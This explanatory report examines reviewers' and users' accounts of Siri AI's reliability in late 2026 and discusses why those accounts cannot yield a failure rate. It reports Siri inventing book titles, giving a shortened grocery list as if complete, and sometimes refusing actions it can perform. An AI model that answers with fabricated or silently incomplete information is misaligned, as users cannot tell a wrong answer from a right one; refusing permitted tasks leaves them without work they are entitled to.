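# Reliability problems reported in Siri AI in late 2026

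## What Siri AI is and why it was still a beta in November 2026

Siri AI is the assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers, watches and headsets. People speak or type to it, and it answers questions, searches their messages and photos, and carries out tasks in apps. Apple rebuilt it around large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and released it to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026. Apple labelled it a "beta", meaning software that its maker does not yet consider finished. It still had that label in November, when reviewers and users were describing it as improved but inconsistent. That month Apple also let all app developers start testing their own Siri AI actions, so the inconsistency may soon affect bookings and purchases as well as timers.

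### What it does

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June and emphasized what it calls personal context, the assistant's ability to search a user's messages, emails and photos. A user can ask for the hotel confirmation number in an old email, or for the restaurant a friend recommended in a text. Onscreen awareness lets the assistant work with what is on the screen. It can also search the web and take actions in apps, such as drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them across a user's devices.

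One request can draw on several of these abilities. In its launch text of 14 September, which the software developer Michael Tsai excerpted in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (2026), Apple described a user viewing a sports team's website who asks Siri to find all the upcoming home games and add them to the calendar. Setting a timer takes only one number, but here Siri has to read the page, tell home games from away games, get the dates right and create an event for each home game in the calendar app.

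In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a book-length review for MacStories, Viticci (2026) judged Apple's models far behind the best American ones and would still use ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. Siri AI won Viticci over in the end because it comes with the device, can search the owner's data, and can act in apps that no outside assistant can operate. Viticci still described these as simpler actions whose results "aren't always perfect".

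### The models, and the older Siri

Siri AI runs on Apple's own Foundation Models, some on the device and others on servers. The servers are part of a system called Private Cloud Compute, where Apple promises not to store or look at personal data. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) reported that Apple built the assistant through a partnership with Google, the maker of the Gemini models.

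Most of the work happens on the servers. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, whom Tsai also quotes, wrote that the main model behind Siri is AFM 3 Cloud. He found that most requests failed on a Mac once the internet connection was off. The same request to the same model can therefore succeed at home and fail on a train, and a user who reports only that "Siri didn't work" may have had either a bad connection or a bad answer.

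Apple now calls the older assistant Siri Classic. People mostly gave it short, set commands; Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch recalled barely using it for years except for menial tasks like timers and alarms. The new version added personal context and onscreen awareness. Users can opt out of the Siri AI beta and then either turn Siri off or go back to Siri Classic. Cunningham found that on the Mac, both choices also bring back the earlier look of Spotlight, Apple's search tool.

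### From a promise in 2024 to the 27.3 betas

Apple first promised a more personal Siri in 2024, and *Apple Unveils Redesigned Siri AI* (Waters, 2026) recounts how the company then struggled to deliver it. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American class action over the delay, about $25 for each eligible iPhone.

Developers could test the new assistant from 8 June, the day Apple announced it. In mid-July Apple opened a public beta of iOS 27, an early version of the whole operating system that anyone could install. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that, as of 9 September, Apple planned a wider release in English on 14 September and five more languages in October. Apple kept to both dates, adding the languages on 26 October with the 27.2 updates. EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta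 Through 27.2 Updates* (2026) noted that Apple classed the new language support as beta too.

On 3 November, Apple opened the Developer Preview in the 27.3 betas, letting any developer connect an app to Siri AI. A second 27.3 beta followed on 16 November and a third on 30 November. Apple has said it will release 27.3 to the public in December but has not named a day, according to MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026). The site expects the release in the first half of the month.

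There is no sign of when Siri AI will leave beta. Apple had already planned the beta label by June, when it said Siri AI would come out "as a beta" and gave no date for dropping the label. Apple did not drop it in any notice published between the September release and mid-November, and the new features that MacDailyNews lists for 27.3 do not include a finished Siri AI.

Judging by the autumn's releases, Apple probably kept the beta label because it was still adding large parts of the product: languages, most third-party apps, limits on use and whole regions. The label is therefore poor evidence about errors. It does not show how often Siri AI fails, and if Apple drops it next year, that will not prove that the failures have stopped.

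### Who can use it, and how much

Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, any iPhone from the 16 onward, iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with the A17 Pro, the MacBook Neo, the Vision Pro, and recent Apple Watches with a suitable iPhone nearby. In June Apple reserved its most powerful on-device model, which makes dictation more accurate, for the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro models, the Vision Pro with an M5 chip, and certain iPads and Macs with at least 12 GB of memory, so two people comparing their experiences of Siri AI may be using slightly different software.

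Geography limits access more. In the European Union, Siri AI works on Macs and the Vision Pro but not on iPhones, iPads or watches. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large technology platforms, for the delay on the iPhone and iPad. In a notice of 26 October, quoted by Tsai in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (2026), Apple said only that it was working with the EU "in an attempt to find a path forward". Mainland China gets its first features from Apple Intelligence, the wider family of AI functions that includes Siri AI, with iOS 27.3 in December. They rely on Alibaba's Qwen model for broader questions, and MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) lists the rebuilt Siri as excluded. In November the assistant handled English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, with traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and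 Vietnamese due by the end of the year. User reports that autumn came from a limited set of countries and, for the first six weeks after release, covered only English.

Apple is also about to limit how much people can use Siri AI each day. It first confirmed the limit in September, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print*. Apple explained in its support document that limits may vary with the feature, the complexity of the request and the demand on the system. The mechanism appeared in the second 27.3 beta. Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) described a free daily allowance for each device, whose size Apple had not disclosed.

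The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying MacRumors, gave the rules in more detail in *苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (2026). Complex requests that need the servers count toward the daily limit, such as using personal information to work out when to leave to arrive on time, but simple commands like setting a 30-minute timer or sending a text do not. Unused allowance does not carry over. Subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, get up to twice the free allowance with 200 GB of storage at $2.99 a month, rising to twenty times with 12 TB at $59.99. MacRumors' *Apple Says iCloud+ Plans Will Not Include Increased Siri AI Usage* (2026) reported that British subscribers get no increase.

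*Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94% in iOS 27.3* (Chawake, 2026) describes a leak on 2 December, according to which the free tier would fall from 320 requests a day to 20 on each device. Apple has not confirmed this. The new limits would start with iOS 27.3, so they cannot explain the problems ordinary users had with 27.2 in November, but they could make the assistant's reliability harder to check. Testing whether a complex request works every time requires repeating it, and ten repeats would use half the daily limit.

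### How other companies' apps connect

Developers have to declare what Siri may do in their apps, using a programming framework called App Intents. Each declared action is an intent. An entity is a piece of the app's content that Siri can refer to, such as an order, a note or a contact. A schema is a type of action or content that Apple has defined in advance, such as sending a message, so that Siri can handle it whichever app it comes from.

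In June, Susan Prescott, who runs Apple's developer relations, presented App Intents as the way for apps to connect to Siri AI (MacTech, *Apple accelerates app development with new intelligence frameworks and advanced tools*, 2026). Developers soon found actions that the App Intents schemas did not cover well. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a post on Apple's forum, the developer zulfishah described an app in which users create tags and attach them to contacts. No schema closely matched those actions, and zulfishah asked whether the new Siri could use them at all, complaining that Apple's materials did not make clear what was possible.

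In a notice of 3 November, quoted in Tsai's *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers* (2026), Apple told developers that Siri AI in the Developer Preview can now carry out any custom action they have built, "from checking a delivery to booking a reservation to placing an order". It can also bring up any entity that an app has added to the Spotlight index, whether or not a schema covers it. For longer tasks, a developer can supply an app skill, which is a set of written instructions on how to combine several actions. Users often won't have to name the app. Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac gave the example of somebody with a ride under way who asks Siri to "change the ride address". Siri should work out which app the request concerns. This is convenient, but it also means that Siri can choose the wrong app.

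### The public beta and the Developer Preview

Two things were in testing in November, and readers of news reports can easily mistake them for one. One is the public beta of Siri AI, the assistant that ordinary owners of a supported iPhone have had since September. The technology site BGR tried this version when it criticized Siri AI in November. The beta already acts in some apps from other companies. At launch, Apple gave texting a friend in WhatsApp and playing a book on Audible as examples, and promised Microsoft Outlook, Notability and Tripsy for later.

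Custom actions are available only in the Developer Preview. Developers can try them in their own apps on a 27.3 beta and share them with internal testers, but cannot yet offer them to customers. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, reported that App Store submissions open in spring 2027. The public release of 27.3 in December will give everyone new actions in Apple's own apps, such as unsubscribing from mailing lists or undoing a sent message, but custom actions, such as booking a table in a restaurant's app, will probably still have to wait until submissions open.

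So the November complaints are indirect evidence about the actions that developers were testing. They are relevant to what the two versions share, above all how well the assistant understands what a user wants. They provide little information about actions that outside companies are still writing, or about parts of the preview that Apple is still repairing. In the second 27.3 beta, for instance, Siri AI could, without first requiring Face ID, Touch ID or a passcode, display app content that the developer had marked as locked. Two weeks later, MacDailyNews reported that the third beta had fixed this. Because the software is changing so quickly, a report of a fault is much more useful when it gives the version number.

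### What "reliable" means

People who call an assistant unreliable may mean that its success rate is low or that it is inconsistent. The success rate is the share of requests it carries out correctly when each is tried once. Consistency is whether the same request succeeds every time it is repeated.

A high success rate does not guarantee consistency. A patchy assistant might always complete nine of a user's ten regular requests and never the tenth, while an erratic one might fail at any of the ten about one time in ten, at random. Both have a success rate of 90 per cent, so a test that tries each request once cannot tell them apart. Users of the patchy assistant soon learn to do the tenth task by hand, but users of the erratic one cannot predict which request will fail. The chance that the erratic assistant completes a given request ten times in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about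 35 per cent.

How Siri fails also matters. In Apple's own example of the home games, if Siri does nothing and shows no error message, that is a silent failure. It wastes the user's time, but someone watching the screen will notice. If Siri adds six of the eight games and reports that it has finished, that is a partial result, and the user may not find out until the day of a missing game. If it adds the away games, or puts the right games into a calendar shared with colleagues, that is a wrong action, and somebody has to undo it. Undoing a calendar change takes a minute, but an order or a message to the wrong person may be impossible to take back, so apps often ask the user to confirm an action before it takes effect. Confirmation can stop a wrong action if the user reads the screen, but it doesn't help with a silent failure, where there is nothing to approve.

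## Reviewers' first-hand accounts

Technology journalists and bloggers began publishing accounts of Siri AI in June 2026, within days of the first developer beta. Most thought it far better than the old Siri. Reviewers disagree about how much to trust it. Some of the sharpest complaints came in two BGR articles in November.

### Getting Siri to respond

Persaud (2026) calls Siri AI a huge upgrade in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, but her first complaint is that it doesn't always work on the first try. Sometimes she opens Siri, sees the bubble that shows it is active, makes her request and gets no response. She writes that this happens often enough "to be a trend".

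She also has trouble using Siri on her Apple Watch. Even when she holds the Watch up to her mouth and speaks quietly, her iPhone answers instead if it is too close, and sometimes even if it is in another room. The only fix she has found is to press and hold the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the Watch, which forces Siri to respond there. At other times the Watch doesn't respond even with no iPhone in sight, and she describes screaming "Hey Siri!" into her wrist in the middle of the street.

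Silence after a request and a Watch that never wakes are failures at different stages, though they feel much alike to the user. If the bubble appears but no answer follows, Siri has started and a later step has failed, possibly speech recognition, the connection or the server's reply. If the Watch doesn't react to "Hey Siri", Siri hasn't started, so a better language model would not help. Persaud had the problem of confusion between phone and Watch before Apple rebuilt Siri, so the new models probably didn't cause it.

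Persaud found that Google's Gemini, on a Pixel Watch 5 and a Pixel 11 Pro phone, more often identified which device she was talking to and rarely failed to wake. She also complains more broadly that Siri AI is still not as good as Gemini, though she thinks it is getting there. Apple built Siri AI in partnership with Google, so the difference in device selection may have less to do with the language model than with the software that picks a device when two detect the same voice.

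TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android*, from September, reported that Gemini on a Pixel needed extra taps before it would listen, while Siri did not. This doesn't contradict Persaud, who was comparing how well each assistant chose between a phone and a watch.

In 9to5Mac's *We need to talk about Siri AI for Apple Watch*, Zac Hall called Siri on the Watch "remarkably unusable" in July and August. Hall advised anyone setting a timer while cooking to take at least 30 seconds off it to allow for the delay. At times Siri could not set an alarm or create a reminder. Shortly before the public release, Apple issued the eighth beta of watchOS 27, the Watch's operating system, and within days Hall thought the problems were gone. A reader with an Apple Watch Ultra 2 replied that the latest beta had not fixed the slowness on that model. Ten days after the public release, the blogger davep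 (2026) reported in *Siri is broken* that Siri still took about 20 seconds to set a timer or reminder, and sometimes failed to set one at all.

Siri AI on the Watch needs a suitable iPhone nearby. If Persaud had left her phone at home, that might explain some of the failures she experienced in the street. However, an error message would be likely in that case, and she got no reply.

### Finding things in messages and email

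Persaud had more luck searching her own data. She asked Siri to confirm the dates of an upcoming vacation and remind her of the place's name, and it found both in her email within seconds. She then opened the booking email and asked how to get from the airport to the resort. Siri combined what was on the screen with a search of her messages and found a group chat where a friend had confirmed there was a free transfer.

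Siri's answer about the free transfer was right and useful, but a traveller who took it to mean that a car would be waiting might have been stranded. Persaud realised that the transfer might not have been booked, and had Siri open a message window so she could ask her friend.

Adorno (2026) had much worse results. *These Are The 5 Most Annoying Things About iOS 27*, dated 27 November, says that Siri AI is great when it works but is largely unreliable, and that most of the time it guesses and gets data wrong. It struggles to find information even in Apple's own Messages, Notes and Calendar apps. When Adorno asked it to recall a fairly recent conversation with a friend about books, it suggested "completely random titles". Visual Intelligence, Apple's feature for interpreting images, tends to get addresses completely wrong.

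Adorno remembered enough of the conversation to know that the titles were wrong. Someone who had forgotten them would have more reason to ask Siri but would be less likely to notice the mistake. Adorno mainly wanted Siri to indicate when it doesn't have an answer. A sign of failure would also have told Adorno when to try something else while Siri was unavailable, either because Apple's servers were down or because it kept "thinking" and never returned an answer.

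Siri AI's message search may have worked for Persaud and failed for Adorno because Persaud asked for one specific fact, with a related email already open. Adorno's request was vaguer, and people can discuss novels without using the word "book", so the search had less to match. The phone's index may also have mattered. After the upgrade to iOS 27, Siri AI has to index the phone's contents before it can search them properly, which can take several days according to Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*. Adorno's article separately complains that the iPhone is always indexing and that Messages syncs badly. If the conversation about books was missing from the index, Siri could not have found it and should have reported finding nothing, but it offered titles anyway.

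Siri's results can also depend on which app holds the information. In July, Engadget's reviewer found that Siri could retrieve delivery updates from Apple's Mail app but not from Gmail, the reviewer's main email app. Two people with identical phones could therefore get different results when asking the same question about a parcel.

### Carrying out actions

The most favourable account of Siri's actions is Benjamin Mayo's *The New Siri AI* (2026), written in August, before the public release. Mayo called Siri "reliably intelligent" despite bugs and glitches, and found that the model understood most requests even when the dictation got some words wrong. Mayo was using Calendar and Reminders more than ever because Siri made it so easy to add and change events. With a place open in Maps, Mayo could tell Siri to add it to the calendar for the weekend, and Siri did so without further help.

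Siri could usually find and use the right action, but only if a developer had built it with App Intents. Siri can see the screen but cannot press buttons, so it couldn't help without one of these actions. Mayo found that this was as true of Apple's own apps and the phone's settings as of other companies' apps.

Two reviews from July describe what happens when Siri lacks the action a user asks for. When a reviewer at Gizmodo asked it to show how much storage the iPhone had left, Siri listed the menus to tap through instead of opening the right screen. When Engadget's reviewer asked about specific settings, Siri gave up immediately, without explaining why it couldn't open them or where to find them.

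Siri did better with a chain of related commands. In July, a Techlicious reviewer asked it to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms there were around that time. Siri named those at 7:33 and 7:36 and turned them on when asked. The reviewer thought the old Siri would have lost track as soon as a request left out the exact times.

In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* (2026), the blogger Nick Heer called the new Siri "*really* capable" and admitted that the hard part was remembering that it can now do things. His main complaint was speed. Pausing audio took several seconds, and he thought it should be instant. The delay matters more here than it would for a harder task, such as searching a year of email, because people can pause a podcast by hand in less time.

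The most direct evidence about other companies' apps comes from *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most* (Singh, 2026). Singh, in India, used Siri AI on an iPhone alongside Gemini on a Pixel. Siri could read out the day's tasks from the to-do app TickTick, add new ones and manage them, and Singh didn't have to name the app each time. When asked to add a task to TickTick, Gemini put it in Google Tasks without checking first. Singh also used Siri several times a week to add groceries to the cart in Blinkit, an Indian delivery app.

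Singh expects readers elsewhere to have the opposite experience, because Gemini works with several shopping and home-service companies in North America. Singh reports that Apple's team in India worked closely with local developers on their Siri integrations. The apps Singh praises may therefore have had more help from Apple than most developers will get when custom actions reach the App Store. Adding milk to a cart is also a low-stakes test, since the shopper can remove it before paying.

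### The faults by type

The faults in these accounts fall into six types, and most of them can spoil an action as easily as an answer.

| Fault | Examples | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Not triggered | The Apple Watch ignores "Hey Siri" (Persaud) | Any |
| Wrong device | The iPhone answers for the Watch (Persaud) | Any |
| Silence | No reply after a request (Persaud); endless "thinking" (Adorno) | Any |
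| Slowness | Several seconds to pause audio (Heer); slow timers on the Watch (9to5Mac) | Mainly simple actions |
| Refusal | Siri will not open a settings screen (Gizmodo, Engadget) | Actions |
| Wrong result | Random book titles and wrong addresses (Adorno) | Answers |

A Watch may not wake, a phone may answer in its place, or Siri may stay silent after the request. All three faults can occur before Siri has worked out what the user wants, so they will presumably affect a restaurant booking as much as a question about the weather. Of the November complaints, these are the most likely to recur with the new third-party actions. Silence after an action has gone through is the most troublesome, because somebody who orders a taxi, hears nothing and asks again may end up with two taxis.

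A response from the wrong device is mostly a nuisance when the user has asked a question, but it can matter more when they have asked for an action. For example, a timer that starts on the phone in the bedroom may not be much use to someone in the kitchen.

Both wrong results in the table are answers rather than actions. The one clear case of a wrong action in these accounts is Gemini saving Singh's task in the wrong app. This is mildly reassuring about Siri, but reviewers mostly tried small actions, such as alarms, calendar entries and items in a cart. Wrong answers can also lead to wrong actions. If Siri misreads the address on a poster and the user asks it to add the event to the calendar, the user can end up in the wrong place even though the calendar action worked.

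The table lists no partial results, but they may not be rare. A reviewer would have to search the mailbox by hand to notice that Siri had left out an email.

### Why the accounts give no failure rate

One careful account is enough to establish that a fault exists. It can also describe how the fault affects daily use, which an error count wouldn't show. Persaud's workaround with the Digital Crown is useful to other owners. Apple could address Adorno's complaint by telling users when a request has failed, which wouldn't require a more capable model.

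These accounts don't show how often Siri fails. Persaud's "trend", Adorno's "most of the time" and Mayo's "pretty reliably" are impressions, and none of the three reviewers gives a number of requests. If an owner makes 30 requests a day and 2 per cent of them fail, that owner will have about 18 failures in a month. That is enough to fill an article about Siri's problems, even though the owner could also honestly write that Siri nearly always works.

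Short trials have the opposite weakness, because they can miss occasional failures. In *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, Bhutani (2026) was impressed by the first developer beta in June. Gemini had repeatedly failed to find an email, while Siri AI produced a draft ready to send. But if an assistant fails at random on one request in fifty, a reviewer who makes 40 requests has a 45 per cent chance of seeing no failure at all. Persaud had used Siri AI since its beta launch and had far more time to run into its faults.

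The type of article also affects how many failures it reports. BGR's two pieces are lists of problems and annoyances. Adorno's also draws on other users' reports, although the random book titles were Adorno's own experience. By contrast, Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, judged a month with the beta against a list of hopes. To estimate a failure rate, a reviewer has to choose the requests in advance and count the results, as David Pogue did with the 125 tests that Tsai mentions.

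The accounts are even weaker evidence of causes. The silences Persaud reported could have come from the microphone, the connection, Apple's servers or the model, which would all have looked the same to her. Adorno couldn't tell whether a server was down or Siri had got stuck. A reviewer could narrow this down by repeating a failed request on another network, or with the Watch switched off, but the articles do not describe any such tests.

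### Why the reviewers disagree

Differences in tasks and devices probably explain more of the disagreement than differences in software version do. Apple changed Siri AI every few weeks, and the version does seem to explain Hall's experience with the Watch, which improved within days of a new beta. If Siri had simply improved with each release, however, the November reviews should have been the most positive, but Adorno wrote the harshest review discussed here a month after Apple released iOS 27.2. One possible reason is that the public release in September brought many more users to Apple's servers, which could have made Siri slower or less available for some people even as the software on their phones improved. No reviewer could check this.

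Persaud complains that the wrong device responds, such as the iPhone answering instead of the Watch, a problem that a reviewer who uses Siri only on an iPhone would never see. Adorno's trouble is less likely to be due to old hardware, since the photographs in that article show an iPhone 18 Pro.

Siri's reliability may also depend on where people use it. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster podfeet (2026) found in October that searching personal information worked well but that requests made on long walks had become "very hit or miss". A weak mobile connection could explain this, since most requests need a server, but so could wind noise or a fault in how Siri controls podcasts.

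Some reviewers disagree partly because they gave Siri different tasks. Mayo praises Siri's work in Calendar and Adorno complains about it, but Mayo was mostly adding and changing events, while Adorno was trying to find information. To add an event, Siri needs a title, a date and perhaps a place, which the user usually supplies. To find one, it has to search everything the user has stored and decide what is relevant. The difference in tasks doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Mayo also called Siri "solid" at searching personal information. Simple commands can fail too. *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) reports trouble with lists and smart home commands.

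The reviewers' expectations affected their verdicts more than they affected the facts they reported. Heer compared Siri AI with a Siri that had fallen short of Apple's marketing for fifteen years, and could forgive a slow pause button. Persaud could compare it with Gemini, and Adorno wanted an assistant whose output needed no checking. But the random book titles were wrong regardless of what the reviewers expected.

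Viticci's change of mind shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In July, Viticci wrote in MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* that the new Siri was probably "not for me at the moment", citing technical problems during beta testing and the lack of support for third-party apps. By September Viticci was calling it a breath of fresh air and wrote, in a passage Tsai quotes, that "by and large, what Apple has built works". Both the software and Viticci's standard had changed over the summer. Viticci had first judged Siri AI against AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. By September Viticci still wanted such a mode but valued Siri AI for its simpler actions in apps.

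## Users' complaints and logs

iPhone owners ask Siri for things that a reviewer may never think to try, and some complain online when it fails. On 9 November, Stinson collected several of these complaints from Reddit for BGR. A few people have also published notes on their own requests, including the successful ones.

### The grocery list

Stinson's article includes a complaint from a Reddit user who asked Siri in a grocery store to mark certain items off a list. Siri did so, but when the user asked what was left, it omitted some of the remaining items, which the user discovered at home. The user tried again "over and over" and got the same "half-right response".

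Siri carried out the action correctly and then gave a wrong answer about the same list, which it had evidently found. Either the app gave Siri only some of the remaining items, or Siri received them all and left some out of its reply. A question about a single missing item might have shown which. For example, if milk was missing from the reply but Siri could correctly answer "Is milk on my list?", then it had access to the item and had left it out.

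Siri's list was incomplete, and the fault was repeatable. If Siri had dropped items at random, a second request would probably have produced a different list, which would have alerted the shopper. Asking twice is a good check on random errors, because an assistant that gets one answer in ten wrong at random will be wrong twice in a row only one time in a hundred. When a fault is repeatable, asking again misleads the user, because the second answer matches the first and makes it look more trustworthy.

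Repeatable faults are easier to fix because engineers can reproduce them while looking for the cause. But the user's repeated tests may be weaker evidence than they seem. If the user ran them all in one conversation, Siri may have reused its earlier answer instead of reading the list again. Repeating the test in a new conversation would have been more reliable.

Persaud knew she had no answer when Siri stayed silent, but a shortened grocery list sounds the same as a complete one, so a shopper will notice the missing items only if she remembers them. The same fault could do more harm in another company's app. If a pharmacy let Siri read out the prescriptions ready for collection, a customer who heard only three of four would have no reason to ask about the fourth.

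Some repeatable faults are obvious. In *Siri AI broken*, a post on Apple's developer forum, someone testing a beta of iOS 27 asked "When is the next Friday the 13th?" and kept getting the reply "Uh oh, something went wrong." Restarting the device and checking the network didn't help. This is a bad failure for such a simple question, but the user can tell that Siri hasn't answered it.

### Lights, locked phones and accents

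The other complaints Stinson mentions are that Siri AI failed to turn on lights, did not read messages aloud unless the user unlocked the iPhone, and did not register commands from people with certain accents. Stinson links to a single Reddit comment for all three, so it is unclear how many people had each problem.

A light that stays off is easy to notice, and trying again does no harm. Some of these failures may be delays, since a person who has waited five seconds in a dark room may well give up and use the switch.

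Siri's refusal to read messages on a locked phone may be deliberate, since otherwise anyone who picked up the phone could ask to hear its owner's messages. The second 27.3 beta had the opposite problem, displaying locked app content without checking who was asking. If the refusal is a security rule, Apple could address the complaint by explaining the rule or offering a setting.

The complaint about accents is the most worrying of the three because it may not show up in an average success rate. If Siri carries out 97 per cent of requests for nine users in ten, but only 77 per cent for the tenth, whose accent it often mishears, its overall success rate is still 95 per cent. A reviewer with a common accent would never notice the problem. The language model may make up for some mishearing, as Mayo found when dictation got a few words wrong, but it cannot help when Siri does not register a command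 at all.

### Why a thread cannot give a failure rate

People rarely start a Reddit thread to report that Siri worked. The grocery story comes from a thread whose title begins "Siri AI absolutely sucks", which is likely to attract similar complaints. Stinson then chose a few of them for an article about what was going wrong. As with the reviews, the total number of requests is unknown. With millions of iPhones in use, the thread could look much the same whether Siri failed at one request in five or one in a hundred.

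The number of articles is also a weak guide to how many users had problems, because journalists who read the same threads may be repeating the same posts. Adorno also mentions users on Reddit and social media who had similar experiences.

Bias can also make Siri AI look better than it is. Stinson describes Siri AI as something owners turn on in settings, and those who dislike it can go back to Siri Classic. Some of the Reddit users preferred the old version and said they would use other chatbots for more specific or personal tasks. As unhappy users leave, average satisfaction among those who remain will rise, even if Apple has fixed nothing.

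Threads are better evidence of what kinds of fault exist. The grocery complaint is specific enough for someone else to try to reproduce. Complaints are also more credible when someone unconnected to the thread describes the same problem. Two complaints in Stinson's article, about smart-home commands and locked phones, closely resemble problems described in a podcaster's notes from October.

### Podfeet's notes from October

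On 30 October podfeet published notes on when Siri AI had been a delight and when it had failed. Three of the six problems below involved requests made on long walks.

| Task | What happened | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Set a reminder to look something up at home | Siri said that podfeet had to unlock the iPhone first | Sometimes |
| Send a message in Telegram | Siri said it couldn't "send a Telegram" | Sometimes, and only lately |
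| Open the garage door from the Watch | Siri missed the command unless podfeet kept the dial pressed for a second after speaking, then took 5 to 10 seconds to pass it on | Regularly |
| Dictate a note with pauses | Siri suggested Voice Control, an accessibility feature, which then produced gibberish | One attempt described |
| Expand an abbreviation with TextExpander, a typing tool | The Mac pasted the clipboard's contents instead | When there was text on the clipboard and podfeet had opened Siri with a keyboard shortcut |
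| Open an old conversation in the Siri app | Another app's windows opened | Sometimes, until macOS 27.2 |

A weak signal or wind noise doesn't explain the refusals well, because Siri heard at least part of the request and was able to reply that the phone was locked or that it couldn't send a Telegram. Podfeet found no pattern in the demands to unlock the phone, and was wearing an unlocked Apple Watch each time.

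The Telegram refusals matter most for third-party actions. Siri usually sends the message, so the action exists and podfeet has permission to use it, but Siri sometimes says that it can't. Podfeet wonders whether Siri interprets the request as one for a Western Union telegram. That may be right, and asking for "a message in Telegram" instead would be an easy test. The refusal was harmless because no message went to the wrong person and podfeet knew that the message had not been sent.

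Siri may not be responsible for all six faults. Voice Control garbled the dictation, although Siri had recommended Voice Control and could not turn it on for podfeet. Podfeet was "98% certain" that Siri caused the TextExpander problem, but had not yet heard back from TextExpander's makers.

Siri gave podfeet some impressive results. While recording a video about an app called Blip, podfeet asked Siri whether they had ever donated to it. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate. It also found the collection time for an order of two Apple HomeView devices. When podfeet phoned a Las Vegas hotel about a reservation, the confirmation number appeared on the iPhone's screen while the call was still ringing, without podfeet asking for it.

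All three successes involved finding information, while most of the failures involved carrying out tasks. Mayo's and Adorno's accounts suggested the opposite. Users' experience so far doesn't show that Siri is generally better at one than the other.

Podfeet's notes also don't give the total number of requests, and they leave out routine requests that worked. For reminders and Telegram messages, podfeet says only that Siri follows instructions "most of the time", which could mean 60 per cent or 95 per cent.

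### Pogue's 24 hours

*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) comes closer to a full record. Pogue, a technology journalist who had just put Siri through 125 tests, used the Siri app's history to publish his requests from 24 hours in September. He made 14 requests between dinner on Wednesday and Thursday evening, and 12 of them worked.

Most of the requests were questions he asked while busy with something else. He asked his Watch for his flight time while packing for a trip. At a hotel desk in Austin, with people queuing behind him, he asked for his loyalty number and Siri read it out. Siri also used his photos to identify a barbecue restaurant he had visited on an earlier trip, and he later found the picture. Only about three of the requests were for actions: splitting a restaurant bill from a photo, correcting a word in a text and sending a picture to his wife.

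In one failure, Pogue asked Siri for a photo of himself with Tim Cook, and Siri said it could find none. Pogue concedes that he had never labelled Cook in his photo library. When he asked instead for photos of himself at Apple Park, Apple's headquarters, Siri brought up the right one.

The other failure came when Pogue, hungry between two conference sessions, asked for the closest food of any kind. Siri named a Farmer's Fridge about 450 feet away and showed a map. Pogue ran there in 98-degree heat and found that it was a vending machine inside a locked government building. The location may have been correct, but the answer didn't mention that the building was locked. Siri had only searched, so he lost a few minutes. If it had also bought a salad, he would have had to get his money back.

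Siri handled 12 of the 14 requests successfully, or about 86 per cent, but Pogue "deliberately picked" a hectic period to show Siri's potential, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often Siri works. Even on a randomly chosen day, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60 to 96 per cent, because there were so few requests. Siri's own history may also miss some failures, since the app presumably records nothing when the Watch doesn't detect "Hey Siri".

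At about the same time, davep had far worse results with easier requests. davep uses Siri on the Watch mostly for timers and reminders, which had been almost instant before the upgrade, when the Watch handled voice commands itself. Under the new system, Siri failed "more often than not". It either said that the main device was unavailable, although the iPhone was in davep's pocket, or kept spinning until it timed out. Siri on the iPhone was no better.

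Davep gives no counts, but making the same few requests before and after the upgrade is a fair comparison, and it suggests that the new software or its servers were at fault. Davep and Pogue are also unlikely to have faced the same failure rate. If Siri had been failing at half of Pogue's requests, he would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer failures in 14. Pogue chose a good day, so the real chance was higher, but Siri's reliability probably varied greatly between owners that month.

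### Surveys and fixes

A survey of randomly chosen owners would avoid much of this bias, but nobody appears to have published one on Siri AI's reliability between October and early December. The closest survey came before the public release. IT之家's *逾7500人洞察* (2026) reported results from UBS Evidence Lab, the Swiss bank's research arm, which had questioned more than 7,500 smartphone users in the United States, Britain, Germany, China and Japan. Twenty-four per cent said they would replace their phone early to get the new Siri and Apple Intelligence, down five points from before, and 31 per cent were indifferent. The survey measured demand, and most respondents could not yet have used the product.

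Even a good survey would miss some incomplete answers, because people can only report the failures they notice. Apple can presumably count errors and timeouts on its servers, but it would find incomplete answers harder to spot because it has promised not to look at the personal data that passes through those servers.

Apple also says little in public about particular faults. When a developer on its forum asked about a bug fix, an Apple engineer replied that staff were "unable to share any updates on specific reports" there. In the reply, which is on a page that also carries the title *Siri AI broken*, the engineer referred the developer to Feedback Assistant, Apple's bug-reporting tool. Apple's silence about a fault is therefore weak evidence that the fault is rare or that nobody is working on it.

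The stray windows have the clearest fix in these accounts. Podfeet reported them to Apple, and another user, Pat Dengler, reproduced the problem. It ended for podfeet with macOS 27.2, though podfeet can't know whether the report prompted the fix.

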